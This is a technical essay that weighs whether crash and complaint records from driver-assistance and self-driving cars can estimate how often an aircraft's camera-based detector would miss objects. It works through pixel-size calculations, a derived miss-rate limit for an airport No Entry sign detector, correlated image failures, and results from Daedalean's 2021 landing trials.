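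The phrase "or responded" could cover several mechanisms. On some cars openpilot only steers and the manufacturer's cruise control does the braking, as 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) points out. On those cars, the sensor that failed may be the carmaker's. Comma.ai also limits how hard openpilot can brake, and its website warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect the system's performance, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). With limited braking, a car could detect a stopped vehicle and still hit it.

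It is also uncertain which software was running in one of the fatal crashes, which appears to have happened in Louisiana in February 2026. A Toyota hit a parked police car that had its warning lights on, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The device in the Toyota seems to have been running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers, but it may not have been controlling the car even if it was switched on.

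Comma.ai has one crash on record for every 6,000 devices, about 59 times Tesla's ratio in the visibility case. These ratios can't be used to compare the two systems' perception, because NHTSA counts collisions with vehicles in the lane for Comma.ai and only crashes in poor visibility for Tesla. How much owners use each system is also unknown.

Collisions with stopped vehicles recur across makers. They prompted the Autopilot investigation, and Ford's hands-free system failed to brake for a stopped vehicle in Philadelphia. NHTSA is also investigating Avride, whose automated cars failed to slow or stop for slow or stationary vehicles in some crashes. But the causes may differ, since one system may fail to detect the vehicle, another may filter out a radar echo, and a third may brake too gently. None of these cases establishes that software failed to detect glare or fog. The US defect investigations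 described here provide evidence of that failure from only one maker.

Phantom braking has also occurred in cars from many manufacturers, according to *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA. She wrote that its cause was still a mystery. NHTSA found that some of the complaint and field data coincided with Tesla's removal of radar in mid-2021. That fits the visibility investigation, since a car without radar has no second kind of sensor to check a misleading image against. The removal of radar can't explain phantom braking in cars that kept it.

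The phantom-braking complaints far outnumber the nine crashes, but they have weaknesses too. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints directly, less than 5 per cent of the roughly 25,900 reports it eventually counted. It also lists 3,547 unique vehicles. If these account for all the reports, there were about seven reports per listed car, and only one Tesla in 200 was reported at all. Seven reports about one car on the same sunny road are much less informative than seven about different cars in different places.

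Reports of phantom braking fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released updates in early 2022 to address the problem, and they may well have worked, though owners may also have tired of reporting it. Changes that reduce false alarms can also increase misses. Nobody has shown that Tesla's changes did this, but NHTSA's questions about trade-offs should help determine whether they did.

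An engineer would have needed complaints to find the phantom braking and crash reports to find the visibility failure.

### Testing a camera on an aircraft

The main reason to expect similar trouble in an aircraft is physical. Direct sunlight can saturate any ordinary camera, and fog reduces contrast in any image taken through it. The Tesla investigation also shows that software designed to recognise these conditions can fail to do so in service, even when they are common. A designer who plans to rely on a similar warning in an aircraft should therefore test it as a safety function in its own right.

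The detector and the warning need to face the same scenes, because separate tests would conceal failures that occur together. Each trial then has one of four outcomes:

| | Warning given in time | No timely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detected | Safe, but possibly an unnecessary interruption | Safe |
| Obstacle missed | The crew can take over | Dangerous |

A designer can directly measure the frequency of the dangerous outcome that NHTSA found in Tesla's crashes, without multiplying two separate failure rates. If 300 independent approaches in glare produce no such outcome, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its frequency is about 1 per cent for glare of the kind tested.

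Timing should be part of the test. A warning one second before impact is nearly useless to a driver, and an aircraft's crew may need many seconds to abandon a landing. A test could start in clear air and gradually add fog or bring the sun into view, recording when the detector first fails to detect the obstacle and when the warning appears. The warning must come early enough for the crew to act, ideally before detection fails. It must also rarely sound in harmless haze, or crews will learn to ignore it.

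None of this produces a prior failure rate from the Tesla record, because the power prior used for nuclear data requires a number of failures and an amount of exposure, and the exposure is missing. Giving the nine crashes a weight of 0.01 would turn them into 0.09 crashes over an unknown distance. If Tesla's mileage and detection distances became public, an aircraft designer could at least compare how much fog and glare shorten detection distance on the road with the results of flight tests. Before converting those results into a miss rate per approach, the designer would have to allow for the longer distances, higher speeds and different backgrounds of flight.

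## How roads and airspace differ for a perception system

In 2016, two engineers from NASA and one from General Motors compared cars with small passenger aircraft in detail and asked whether self-flying aircraft could be a simple spin-off from driverless cars. In *Transformational Autonomy and Personal Transportation*, Goodrich, Nickolaou and Moore predicted that the technology for controlling a car would carry over, but that perception would need separate development for aviation.

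### Three loops

In this comparison, operating any vehicle involves three loops that run at the same time. The mission loop plans the trip and revises the plan on the way. The manoeuvre loop uses the perception system's picture of the surroundings to choose a path for the next few seconds. The motion loop works the steering and brakes, or an aircraft's control surfaces, to keep the vehicle on that path.

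A phone app can handle most of the mission loop for a car, but US rules require a pilot to know the forecast weather, fuel needs, alternative airports and runway lengths before a cross-country flight. Someone also has to check the balance of the load and look for ice, because a thin layer of frost, which hardly affects a car, makes an aircraft unfit to fly if it forms on the wings.

In the manoeuvre loop, planning is generally easier for aircraft than for cars because airways extend four miles either side of their centre line and other traffic is sparse. This advantage doesn't extend to perception. An aircraft has to detect other aircraft, birds, turbulent cloud and icing, as well as uncharted towers and power lines near the ground, and people, animals and debris on the runway. The driverless car prototypes of 2016 sensed little beyond about 180 metres, because software struggled to work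 out which lane a more distant object was in when the road curved or sloped. For anything farther away, such as the next bend, they relied on detailed stored maps. An aircraft can't use a stored map to locate moving hazards such as birds.

Cars and aircraft are most alike in the loops that control their motion. A car's steering and speed are largely independent of each other, while a quick turn in an aeroplane takes coordinated changes to the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle. Goodrich and colleagues estimated that an aircraft's control loop would be 2 to 2.5 times as complex as a car's but would use essentially the same technology. They expected mass-produced car parts to make the aircraft's loop cheaper.

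The loops also help sort a failure record. If a car detects a stopped vehicle but brakes too weakly and hits it, the failure was in the motion loop, so the crash shouldn't count towards an estimate of missed objects.

### The predictions ten years on

So far, the prediction about perception looks right. Around 2019, Hadhazy wrote in the magazine Aerospace America about Wayfinder, an Airbus project to let aircraft land without special equipment at the airport. Its head, Arne Stoschek, had worked on self-driving cars and credited the car industry's "huge investment". Wayfinder used the same general methods as carmakers, but the team had to train its neural network on images of runways, many of them simulated. The network could then identify real runways from several kilometres away. In 2026, regulators were still working out how to approve learned components for aircraft.

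The prediction about control is harder to judge. The Air Current reported that in 2022 Sikorsky flew a Black Hawk helicopter with no safety pilot on board, using technology it had also installed in a small cargo airliner. Automated control therefore works in the air, but Sikorsky is a helicopter maker, so its flight is little evidence that cheap car parts are now used in aircraft.

Goodrich and colleagues also thought that if cars fell short of full automation, they would probably have very reliable control but need human help when perception struggled in unusual situations. That is a fair description of self-driving cars in 2026. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, says that all self-driving cars still have remote operators. She says Waymo's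 cars stopped during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 because they were waiting to hear from their remote operators.

### Ten seconds before a collision

A car travelling at 70 mph towards a stopped car covers 313 metres in ten seconds. Two light aircraft flying straight at each other at 140 mph each close at 280 mph, four times the car's speed, so the gap between them shrinks by 1,252 metres in the same time.

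Give both the same camera, with 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree field of view. Near the centre of the picture, an object spans

pixels = 3,326 × size / distance

where size and distance are both in metres. The constant is half the picture's width in pixels divided by the tangent of half the field of view.

At 313 metres, a stopped car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high spans 19 by 16 pixels and fills about 305 pixels. At 1,252 metres, a four-seat aircraft seen from the front has an 11-metre wingspan that stretches across 29 pixels, but its wing is 0.2 metres thick and only half a pixel high. Its fuselage, at 1.2 by 1.5 metres, covers about 3 by 4 pixels. The whole aircraft fills about 28 pixels, less than a tenth as many as the car.

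| Time to impact | Distance to stopped car | Pixels it fills | Distance to oncoming aircraft | Pixels it fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 939 m | 34 | 3,755 m | 3 |
| 10 seconds | 313 m | 305 | 1,252 m | 28 |
| 5 seconds | 156 m | 1,220 | 626 m | 113 |

The aircraft also has to act earlier. If each vehicle needs three seconds to recognise the danger and begin to respond, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared must detect the stopped vehicle from about 192 metres, where it fills about 810 pixels. An aircraft banking at 30 degrees takes about seven seconds to move 150 metres sideways, so it must detect the other aircraft from about 1,290 metres, where it fills about 27 pixels, a thirtieth as many as the stopped vehicle.

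A longer lens would enlarge the oncoming aircraft but narrow the view. Enlarging it to 810 pixels would shrink the field of view from 60 degrees to about 12, and covering the original view would then take about 30 such cameras. Motion also helps little, because if neither aircraft turns, the oncoming one stays at the same point in the picture and only grows.

These figures mean that a road record of crashes and near misses mostly covers objects that look much larger than the ones an aircraft has to find. They don't give a miss rate, because detection also depends on contrast. A dark aircraft against bright cloud may stand out at 27 pixels, while a grey car on a wet grey road may not stand out at 810.

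### The differences side by side

The table uses the light aircraft from the calculation and the visibility rules that Goodrich and colleagues took as a rough guide to range.

| | Car | Light aircraft | Easier for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection range | About 180 metres in 2016, with maps beyond | Half a mile for a runway, 3 miles for other aircraft in most airspace | Car |
| Closing speed | 70 mph towards a stopped vehicle | 280 mph head-on | Car |
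| Apparent size at ten seconds | 305 pixels | 28 pixels | Car |
| Background | Buildings, signs, people, litter | Often plain sky, but cluttered ground below the horizon | Aircraft, at height |
| Weather | Obscures other objects | Obscures other objects, and is itself a hazard to detect | Car |
| Rarity of encounters | Other vehicles almost constantly | Hours without a conflict | Aircraft in use, car in testing |
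| Rules and infrastructure | Signs and markings made for human eyes | Controllers, radio contact, routes defined by electronic navigation | Aircraft |
| Fallback | Stop at the roadside | Fly on until it can land | Car |

Weather adds a perception task that road records don't cover. Under standard guidance, pilots should stay at least 20 miles from active thunderstorms, and the radar images sent to a cockpit by data link can be more than 15 minutes old. An aircraft flying itself would need to judge from a cloud's shape and height whether it holds hail or severe turbulence. Car cameras don't make this kind of judgment, so driving data can't be used to estimate how often an aircraft's system would miss a dangerous cloud.

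Testing takes longer when encounters are rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses fewer than one encounter in 1,000, an assessor needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss. That would take 3,000 hours for a car that approaches a stopped vehicle once an hour, but 3 million hours for an aircraft that meets another on a collision course once in 1,000 hours. Rare encounters also make false alarms harder to tolerate. If a detector raised one false alarm every ten hours, about 9 per cent of the alarms in the car would be false, compared with 99 per cent in the aircraft.

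The fallback determines how long perception has to keep working after something goes wrong. Goodrich and colleagues estimate that a car can go from cruising speed to a reasonably safe stop at the roadside in well under a minute. An aircraft flying at 140 mph, 20 miles from an airport, needs almost nine minutes to get there and then has to find the runway, possibly with the same impaired camera. A Tesla that recognised fog in time could slow down and stop, but an aircraft that recognised it would still have to reach a runway and land.

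### A general warning about machine vision

Missy Cummings argues that failures on the road are a warning about machine vision in general. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) attributes many of them to brittleness, an algorithm's inability to adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. When snow covers part of a lane marking or a branch hides part of a sign, a person fills in the rest from experience, but a detector trained on complete markings and signs may fail. She doubts that engineers can keep up by adding examples of each new condition to the training data. Her slides for a workshop on drones, *Deploying AI*, offer five lessons from self-driving cars for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker".

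In IEEE Spectrum, she described a March 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise, its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected lidar data that showed the true position. An aircraft that uses a stored description of a runway to interpret its camera images could make the same mistake if the runway had changed.

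Her test-track work is more direct evidence. Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022), in *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, hired three cars each of two 2021 models with driver assistance. They drove each car at 40 mph towards an inflatable pedestrian in a shirt and jeans, which an operator pulled across the track on a rope. The sun was high and the sky bright. Half the trials used degraded lane markings to test whether these affected pedestrian detection. The degraded markings did not appear to affect braking.

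The Model A cars gave no sign of detecting the pedestrian dummy in 120 trials. The Model B cars displayed a pedestrian icon in 122 of 123 trials and braked in 103. Two of the three Model B cars braked very consistently, while the third braked in only about 60 per cent of its trials and typically detected the dummy 30 metres later. Each of the three also accelerated once with the dummy ahead, always where the lane markings were in good condition.

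One weakness of the test is that, for safety, the researchers timed the dummy to be just clear of the car's path even if the car didn't brake. A car that kept going may therefore have correctly predicted that it would miss the dummy. The description of Model A's features mentions no pedestrian display, so a Model A car that detected the dummy but predicted no collision could have looked the same as one that never detected it. This can't explain the three accelerations or the late detections by one Model B car.

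The results support Cummings's warning, since a product on sale behaved erratically in a task that looks easy. But they are also evidence against using road data to calculate an aircraft's detection rate. Two car models gave nearly opposite results with the same dummy, track and speed, and one car differed from two others of the same model. An engineer who couldn't predict Model B's detection rate from Model A's would be very unlikely to predict an aircraft's from either.

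Car systems have also improved since 2021. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that the cars in its night tests avoided the pedestrian 60 per cent of the time, up from none in 2019. Results still varied by model, and high-visibility clothing helped some cars avoid the pedestrian but stopped others from detecting the pedestrian at all. UMTRI (2026), a study by the University of Michigan's transport research institute and General Motors, found that in ordinary traffic pedestrian braking reduced injury crashes involving a pedestrian in front of the car by 35 per cent. An inconsistent system can still save lives as long as a driver is there to catch many of its misses. Because the 35 per cent measures what the system adds to a human driver, it can't be converted into a miss rate for an aircraft without a pilot.

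### Is the sky easier?

Several engineers think aircraft have the simpler task. *Remote piloting through crowded skies looms large for air taxi developers* (Brinkmann, 2022) quotes Qing Tian, a computer scientist who works on object detection for cars, as saying that the air has "no pedestrians, no intersections and few other vehicles". In a 2017 talk reported by GeekWire, Cummings herself called cars the hardest form of transport to automate, because pilots don't have dozens of distracted drivers close by.

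They are right about background, traffic and rules, at least at cruising height. Tian also suggested that an aircraft may have much more time to react to another aircraft, but the camera described above gives it less. The stopped car fills 305 pixels ten seconds before impact, while the oncoming aircraft reaches that size only three seconds before. Aircraft get their lead time from radio, radar and controllers, which can reveal other traffic long before a camera could. Birds and kites have no radio, so the camera may be the only way to detect them.

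Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State, objected to the comparison with cars for a different reason. She told Brinkmann that most of the automation in airliners operates at high altitude, where there is almost nothing to hit. Air taxis would fly low, among birds, trees and kites, and in 2022 nobody had a system for testing the technology in those conditions and proving to the FAA that it worked. This also limits what engineers can infer from aviation's own record, because decades of safe autopilot use at 35,000 feet included very few of the situations an air taxi would face at 500 feet.

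Stoschek told Hadhazy that flight is difficult because it is three-dimensional, "basically 10 times faster than cars, and you cannot stop". The tenfold figure fits an airliner cruising at 900 km/h, but two light aircraft meeting head-on close at only four times the speed of the car in the calculation. Hadhazy notes that air taxis and delivery drones would fly at speeds closer to a car's. A drone that can hover can also stop. An assessor therefore has to fill in the table separately for each type of aircraft, and a small drone's column may look more like the car's than the airliner's.

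The two industries also start from different safety standards. Mike Sinnett of Boeing said in 2017 that carmakers had to do better than 40,000 road deaths a year, while aviation had to be "as good as zero". This difference affects how many misses are acceptable, not how many occur, so it is a reason to reject carmakers' standard for aviation but not their data.

The Air Current objects more broadly that airlines owe their safety to a system of procedures, maintenance, air traffic control and trained crews. It cites Jon Holbrook, a NASA scientist, who calculated from an analysis of airline flights that pilots deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20 per cent of normal flights. That is more than 157,000 interventions for every serious accident to which pilot error contributes. Accident reports leave out these successful interventions, just as car crash reports leave out drivers who braked in time.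 Aircraft accident rates, like car crash rates, are therefore a poor guide to how the machinery would perform alone.

### Environment factors for electronic parts

Given these differences, an engineer might hope for a single number that converts a road miss rate into an airborne one. Electronics engineers have used such numbers for decades. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991), better known as MIL-HDBK-217F, gives formulas for the failure rates of resistors, microchips and other parts, with a factor for the environment where each part will work. The 1991 revision cut the number of these factors from 27 to 14. Reliability Analytics, a company that publishes tools based on the handbook, lists separate categories for helicopters and for the areas of fighters and of cargo aircraft that a crew can't enter. It also lists a category for orbiting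 spacecraft, where conditions are close to benign conditions on the ground.

Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, give the handbook's formula for a microchip as

failure rate = π_Q × (C₁ × π_T × π_V + C₂ × π_E) × π_L

C₁ reflects the complexity of the chip and C₂ that of its package. The other terms adjust for quality (π_Q), temperature (π_T), voltage (π_V), environment (π_E) and how long the design has been in production (π_L). For the plastic-cased chips in its systems, NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, sets π_Q at 4 and π_E at 0.5 in protected places and 5 in normal ones. With invented values of 1 for π_L, 0.01 for C₁ × π_T × π_V and 0.004 for C₂, the chip fails 0.048 times per million hours in a protected place and 0.12 times in a normal one. The failure rate rises only 2.5-fold when the environment factor rises tenfold, because that factor multiplies only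 the package term.

Peter and colleagues argue that engineers should abandon the method in the Department of Defense's handbook *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment*. Its models are curves fitted to field data. They assume a constant failure rate, leave out the physical process that makes a part fail, and could be badly wrong outside the range of that data. When engineers extended a model for 4-kilobit memory chips to 64-kilobit ones, it predicted a failure every 13 seconds. The final amendment, labelled "for guidance only", dates from 1995, when the features on a chip typically measured about 500 nanometres, compared with 22 by the time of the critique. By the 1990s, most failures came from design, manufacturing and software interfaces, which a list of parts doesn't cover.

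### Why perception has no such multiplier

Even these disputed factors depend on conditions that perception doesn't meet. A capacitor does the same job in a lorry and in a helicopter, and the helicopter mostly subjects it to more heat and vibration. The same failure mechanisms plausibly operate in both, but faster in the helicopter. A detector that moves from a car to an aircraft has to find different objects, at different sizes, against different backgrounds. The handbook could also draw on field data on similar parts from many environments, whereas few detectors have a public record that includes exposure in even one domain.

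A road-to-air multiplier would also differ between detectors. Suppose two detectors each miss one object in 10,000 at 810 pixels, but at 27 pixels the first misses one in 5,000 and the second misses one in two. The right multiplier is 2 for the first and 5,000 for the second, but a record of large, nearby objects would not distinguish them. A multiplier is also useless when the source record contains no failures, as with Ariane 4, because any multiple of zero is zero.

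Engineers who rejected the handbook's approach preferred to study the physical process behind each failure, and engineers could do something similar for perception. A carmaker could measure how a detector's miss probability changes with the number of pixels an object fills, its contrast and the position of the sun. An aircraft designer could then look up the miss probability for the sizes and contrasts expected in flight. Road cameras do capture objects that small, since a car about 1,050 metres away fills 27 pixels. But missing a car at that distance does no harm, so it never leads to a crash report, a complaint or a recall.

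## Deriving the tolerable miss rate of an airport sign detector

A measured miss probability is useful to an aircraft designer only if the highest tolerable value is also known. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives that limit for one small system from the consequences of a failure. While an aircraft taxis, the system uses a camera and a neural network to look for No Entry signs, and it warns the crew if the aircraft is nearing a restricted area. Few aircraft tasks are closer to a car's, since the system has to find a sign beside a paved surface while moving at no more than 30 knots (about 35 mph).

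### From severity to a limit per sign

Pilots still look for signs themselves and slow down near restricted areas, so the system mainly protects a distracted crew. A missing or false warning therefore counts as a minor failure, one that slightly reduces safety margins, slightly adds to the crew's work or causes passengers some discomfort. FAA guidance sets the safety objective for minor failures at 0.001 per flight hour.

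The next step is to divide that allowance among the possible causes. For an earlier version of the system, Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, drew up a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine into larger ones. Pai corrected it in places. The original treated a missing warning as a total loss of the warning function, although a system in full working order can still overlook a sign. Pai kept its budget of 0.0004 per flight for signs that the network misses. An average flight is assumed to last four hours and to pass two No Entry signs, so Pai halved the budget:

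0.0004 / 2 = 0.0002

Pai calls this a limit per flight, but dividing by the number of signs makes it a limit per sign. The system may miss at most one sign in 5,000.

The derivation starts from a judgement that other engineers have made differently. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) considers three uses of a similar detector. It assigns level D, the lowest with any safety effect, to a display that helps the pilot, level C to cockpit warnings or automatic braking, and level B or A to fully autonomous taxiing. Level C usually corresponds to a major failure, for which the objective is 100 times stricter than Pai's.

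### From twelve images to one warning

The network examines each camera image separately, and a simple program then decides whether enough of the images contained a sign. The time available limits the number of images. Detection has to begin no more than 85 metres from the sign. Pai assumes the pilot takes three seconds to react, during which an aircraft moving at 30 knots covers about 46 metres. It covers another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. Pai uses 12 images, which implies roughly ten a second.

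The program confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. It fails if the network misses seven or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of failure is

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds down for safety and requires a miss probability of at most 0.1 per image. At exactly 0.1, the program would miss about one sign in 20,000, a quarter of what the objective allows.

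The same formula gives a maximum p of 0.17 if the program needs five detections to confirm a sign, and 0.08 if it needs seven. Pai, working from a graph, gives a range of 0.087 to 0.177. In their 2024 study, Dmitriev and colleagues used a different probability distribution and chose five detections with a maximum p of 0.19. With those values, Pai's formula gives about four missed signs in 10,000, twice the allowed rate. Requiring fewer detections also makes the program more likely to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai leaves false detections for later work and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic without them.

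Under the 0.1 limit, the network should also miss no more than two images in any set of 12. This threshold is the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation, or 18.7 per cent, rounded down to a whole number of images. A detector that just meets the 0.1 limit would break this rule at about 11 per cent of signs even if its misses were independent, so the rule makes more sense as a prompt to investigate than as a hard limit.

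The other requirement concerns testing. Pai wants the measured miss rate to lie within 0.012 of the true one, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, with at most a 0.001 chance of a larger error. A standard inequality then gives

number of images ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

These images must be independent of one another and representative of actual use.

### Images that fail together

Pai assumes that the camera works normally and captures the scene accurately, that nothing else in view resembles a No Entry sign, that the data arrive intact and in order, and that preprocessing adds nothing misleading. The first assumption arguably excludes cases where the sun blinds the camera. The formula also treats the 12 images as independent, although Pai acknowledges that they are not.

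The network always gives the same answer to the same image, so its miss probability is the share of images it gets wrong, weighted by how often each occurs. A taxiing aircraft moves at most 1.5 metres in the tenth of a second between two successive images, so the network will usually get both right or both wrong.

Suppose a less strict program confirms a sign after a single detection, and a poor network misses the sign in each image with probability 0.3. If the misses are independent, the network misses the sign in all 12 images with probability 0.3^12, or about 5 times in 10 million, which is far below the limit. Now suppose glare blinds the camera throughout one encounter in 1,000. The system then misses at least one sign in 1,000, which is five times the limit, but the average miss rate per image rises only from 0.3 to 0.3007.

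Pai's stricter program, which needs six detections, has the same weakness:

| How the network misses images | Average miss probability per image | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Independently, but glare also blinds the camera in one encounter in 1,000 | 0.1009 | 1 in 950 |
| All 12 images of a sign or none of them | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |

All three networks are below the limit of 0.124 per image, but only the first meets the objective.

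Pai answers that the formula only sets the requirements, and that engineers must verify them on real sequences of images. This is reasonable if they test the limit per sign as well as the limit per image. But Pai also writes that the requirements meet the objective "by construction", which holds for the per-image limit only if misses are independent. Testing per sign takes much more work. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, engineers need about 15,000 encounters without a miss. If they wrongly counted every image as independent, they would need only 26,393 images, which they could collect from 2,200 encounters. Glare that blinds the camera in one encounter in 1,000 would then spoil about 26 of those images, too few to change the average noticeably.

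There are good reasons to expect misses to cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that a system's inputs can drift into a region where the software fails and stay there for a while. Conditions can also become steadily harder, or a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state. Pai's network keeps no memory of earlier images, so the last reason doesn't apply, but an aircraft turning towards a low sun could easily cause the other two.

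Salako and Zhao describe clustering with one extra number, the probability q that one failure is followed by another. If the network misses 10 per cent of images overall, it misses all 12 with probability 0.1 × q^11. At a q of about 0.57, which doesn't seem high for images a tenth of a second apart, these complete failures alone account for all the failures the objective allows.

Measurements from an aircraft show how long errors can last. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a joint project with the FAA to study a camera system made by Daedalean, a Swiss company. One of the system's neural networks measures the position and angles of the runway in each image. On average across the real approaches in the training data, its errors took 2.7 to 3.5 seconds to become effectively uncorrelated. These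 were measurement errors, not missed objects, and another network may behave differently. But if misses of airport signs lasted as long, Pai's 12 images in 1.2 seconds would count as about one independent image.

Balduzzi and colleagues nevertheless assumed that misses were independent when they estimated how often the system would lose track of a runway, and noted that a complete assessment would have to include correlations. With a miss probability of 0.1 per image, they calculated a 1.6 per cent chance of losing track at least once in five minutes if that takes five misses in a row, and about 1.6 in 10 million if it takes ten. The system takes six images a second, so this 100,000-fold improvement comes from waiting less than a second longer. The extra wait would not help if glare hid the runway for three seconds, because the system would still miss more than ten images in a row.

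Shared causes matter more as the objective becomes stricter. If Pai had judged the failure to be major, and the limit per sign had fallen from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500,000, the limit per image would have fallen only from 0.124 to about 0.06. But the stricter limit would allow glare to blind the camera in at most 1 in 500,000 encounters, even if the network never missed a sign otherwise.

### What a road record could contribute

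A carmaker's miss rate for traffic signs could serve as a prior for the 0.1 if the carmaker sorted its images by the apparent size of the sign, its distance, the speed of the car and the light. Speed should be the easiest to match, because taxiing aircraft move about as fast as cars in a city. Distance is harder, and even images of airport signs may not match. Dmitriev and colleagues specified distances of only 10 to 16 metres for the runway sign classifier, but an aircraft at 30 knots needs 20 metres to stop even if the pilot reacts instantly. They also specified fair weather, rain, snow and fog, and four times of day, but not the position of the sun.

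A modest mismatch matters a great deal because Pai's formula magnifies it:

| Miss probability per image | Signs missed, if images fail independently |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 260 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 26 |

If the road rate is 0.1 and the true airport rate is 0.2, the estimate for missed signs will be about 80 times too low. So an assessor who thinks miss rates in comparable domains vary by a factor of two or three learns little from the road rate about whether the system meets its objective.

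The average miss rate per image is also easy to measure at an airport, because a network that misses one image in ten produces plenty of misses. A thousand independent images would give an estimate within about two percentage points. Rare events that blind the camera for a whole encounter are much harder to study on a taxiway. An aircraft that passes two No Entry signs per flight needs 500 flights to reach 1,000 encounters, while ten thousand cars that each pass 50 signs a day have half a million encounters daily.

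For this system, evidence of shared causes may therefore matter more than an average miss rate. The most useful road record would show how often a car passed a sign without detecting it in any image, why, and how long the cause lasted. A carmaker could find these cases by comparing detections with a map of known signs. The frequency of glare would still have to be estimated from the directions of the taxiways and the times of the flights. But data on how long glare, dirt or spray affects a camera at 35 mph might carry over fairly well, as might evidence that the warning software failed to detect the problem, which NHTSA alleges in the Tesla case.

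Such a record could also help a designer decide which safeguards are worth adding. Dmitriev and colleagues built their runway sign classifier from two neural networks of different design. Different people implemented the networks in different programming languages, and the training images came from two flight simulators. A monitor blocks the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign or draw boxes that overlap too little. This is a sensible defence against a mistake in one network or its training data. But both networks receive images from the same camera, so in strong glare they could wrongly agree that there is no sign.

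### A road model that counts every frame

*MTBF Model for AVs*, which models car collisions, also derives a limit on perception errors from a target for the whole vehicle. Its benchmark is human drivers on German motorways, who caused 19,980 severe crashes over 252.8 billion kilometres in 2019, or about one every 130,000 hours at an average of 100 km/h. From 150 hours of drone recordings of motorway traffic, the study estimated that missing the vehicle ahead would be dangerous about 20 per cent of the time. To have no more than one severe crash in a million hours, a car could therefore make at most one severe perception miss in about 200,000 hours.

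The two chains allow for other safeguards at different points. In the road model, most misses are harmless because no slower vehicle is close ahead. Pai counts every missed sign as a failure, even if the pilot sees it, but starts from a lenient objective because a pilot is present. An engineer who applied the motorway model's limit to an aircraft would therefore also be assuming German traffic conditions.

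The road model multiplies the miss rate by the share of dangerous situations, which assumes the two are unrelated. Heavy rain could increase both, by obscuring vehicles and making drivers ahead brake. The model also treats each image, or frame, as a new situation. In a trial with a lidar detector and 1.4 hours of recordings, the study found three dangerous misses lasting 17 frames in total. Counting every frame gives 12.1 misses an hour (the study mistakenly writes "errors/second") and a severe crash about every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss once would give a severe crash about every 2.3 hours. Neither figure applies to a real robotaxi, because the detector was an academic one and the study assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still.

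Ignoring the link between successive frames makes the car look worse in the road model, because the model counts a single long miss many times. It makes the aircraft system look better in Pai's formula, because the formula spreads long misses across many signs. The road model's developers plan to include the duration of errors.

A stopped-car example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* shows why the duration of a failure matters. A tracking program keeps a record of the car ahead until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Five further misses lead to a crash, although fourteen misses scattered along the road would be harmless. *TRIM* (2026), a study of lidar detectors, reports that missed objects often develop gradually as something blocks the view or a sensor degrades. Its monitor, which follows the detector's internal signals across several frames, distinguished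 failures better than an otherwise matching monitor that used one frame at a time.

Perception may not be the main source of risk in such a chain. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) simulated cars in which both perception and the driving software could fail. Depending on the run, the driving software failed in one in a million or one in 100,000 cases after timely and correct detection, and in up to one in 1,000 after a perception failure. The driving software was still the main source of risk because perception failures were rare. All these rates were assumptions, so the finding depends on perception failures being as rare in reality.

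### Eighteen approaches in Florida

Daedalean demonstrated its landing system to the FAA on 31 March 2021. A Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing made two flights and 18 approaches, not counting the final landing of each flight. The system was meant to guide the pilot from about 2 nautical miles to 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, in daylight. Some of the runways were in its training data and others were new to it. The main account by Balduzzi and colleagues gives these results:

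| Runway | Approaches | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10, in the training data | 4 | Midday, clear | Good guidance, but the system lost the runway for a few seconds on two approaches with sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L, new | 4 | Midday, clear | Good on two; on the other two it never locked on to the right runway |
| Vero Beach 12R, new | 3 | Low sun, severe glare | Good on all three |
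| Sebastian 23, little training data | 7 | Around and after sunset | Guidance began 1.4 nautical miles out at first, and later as the light faded, but always more than 1 nautical mile out |

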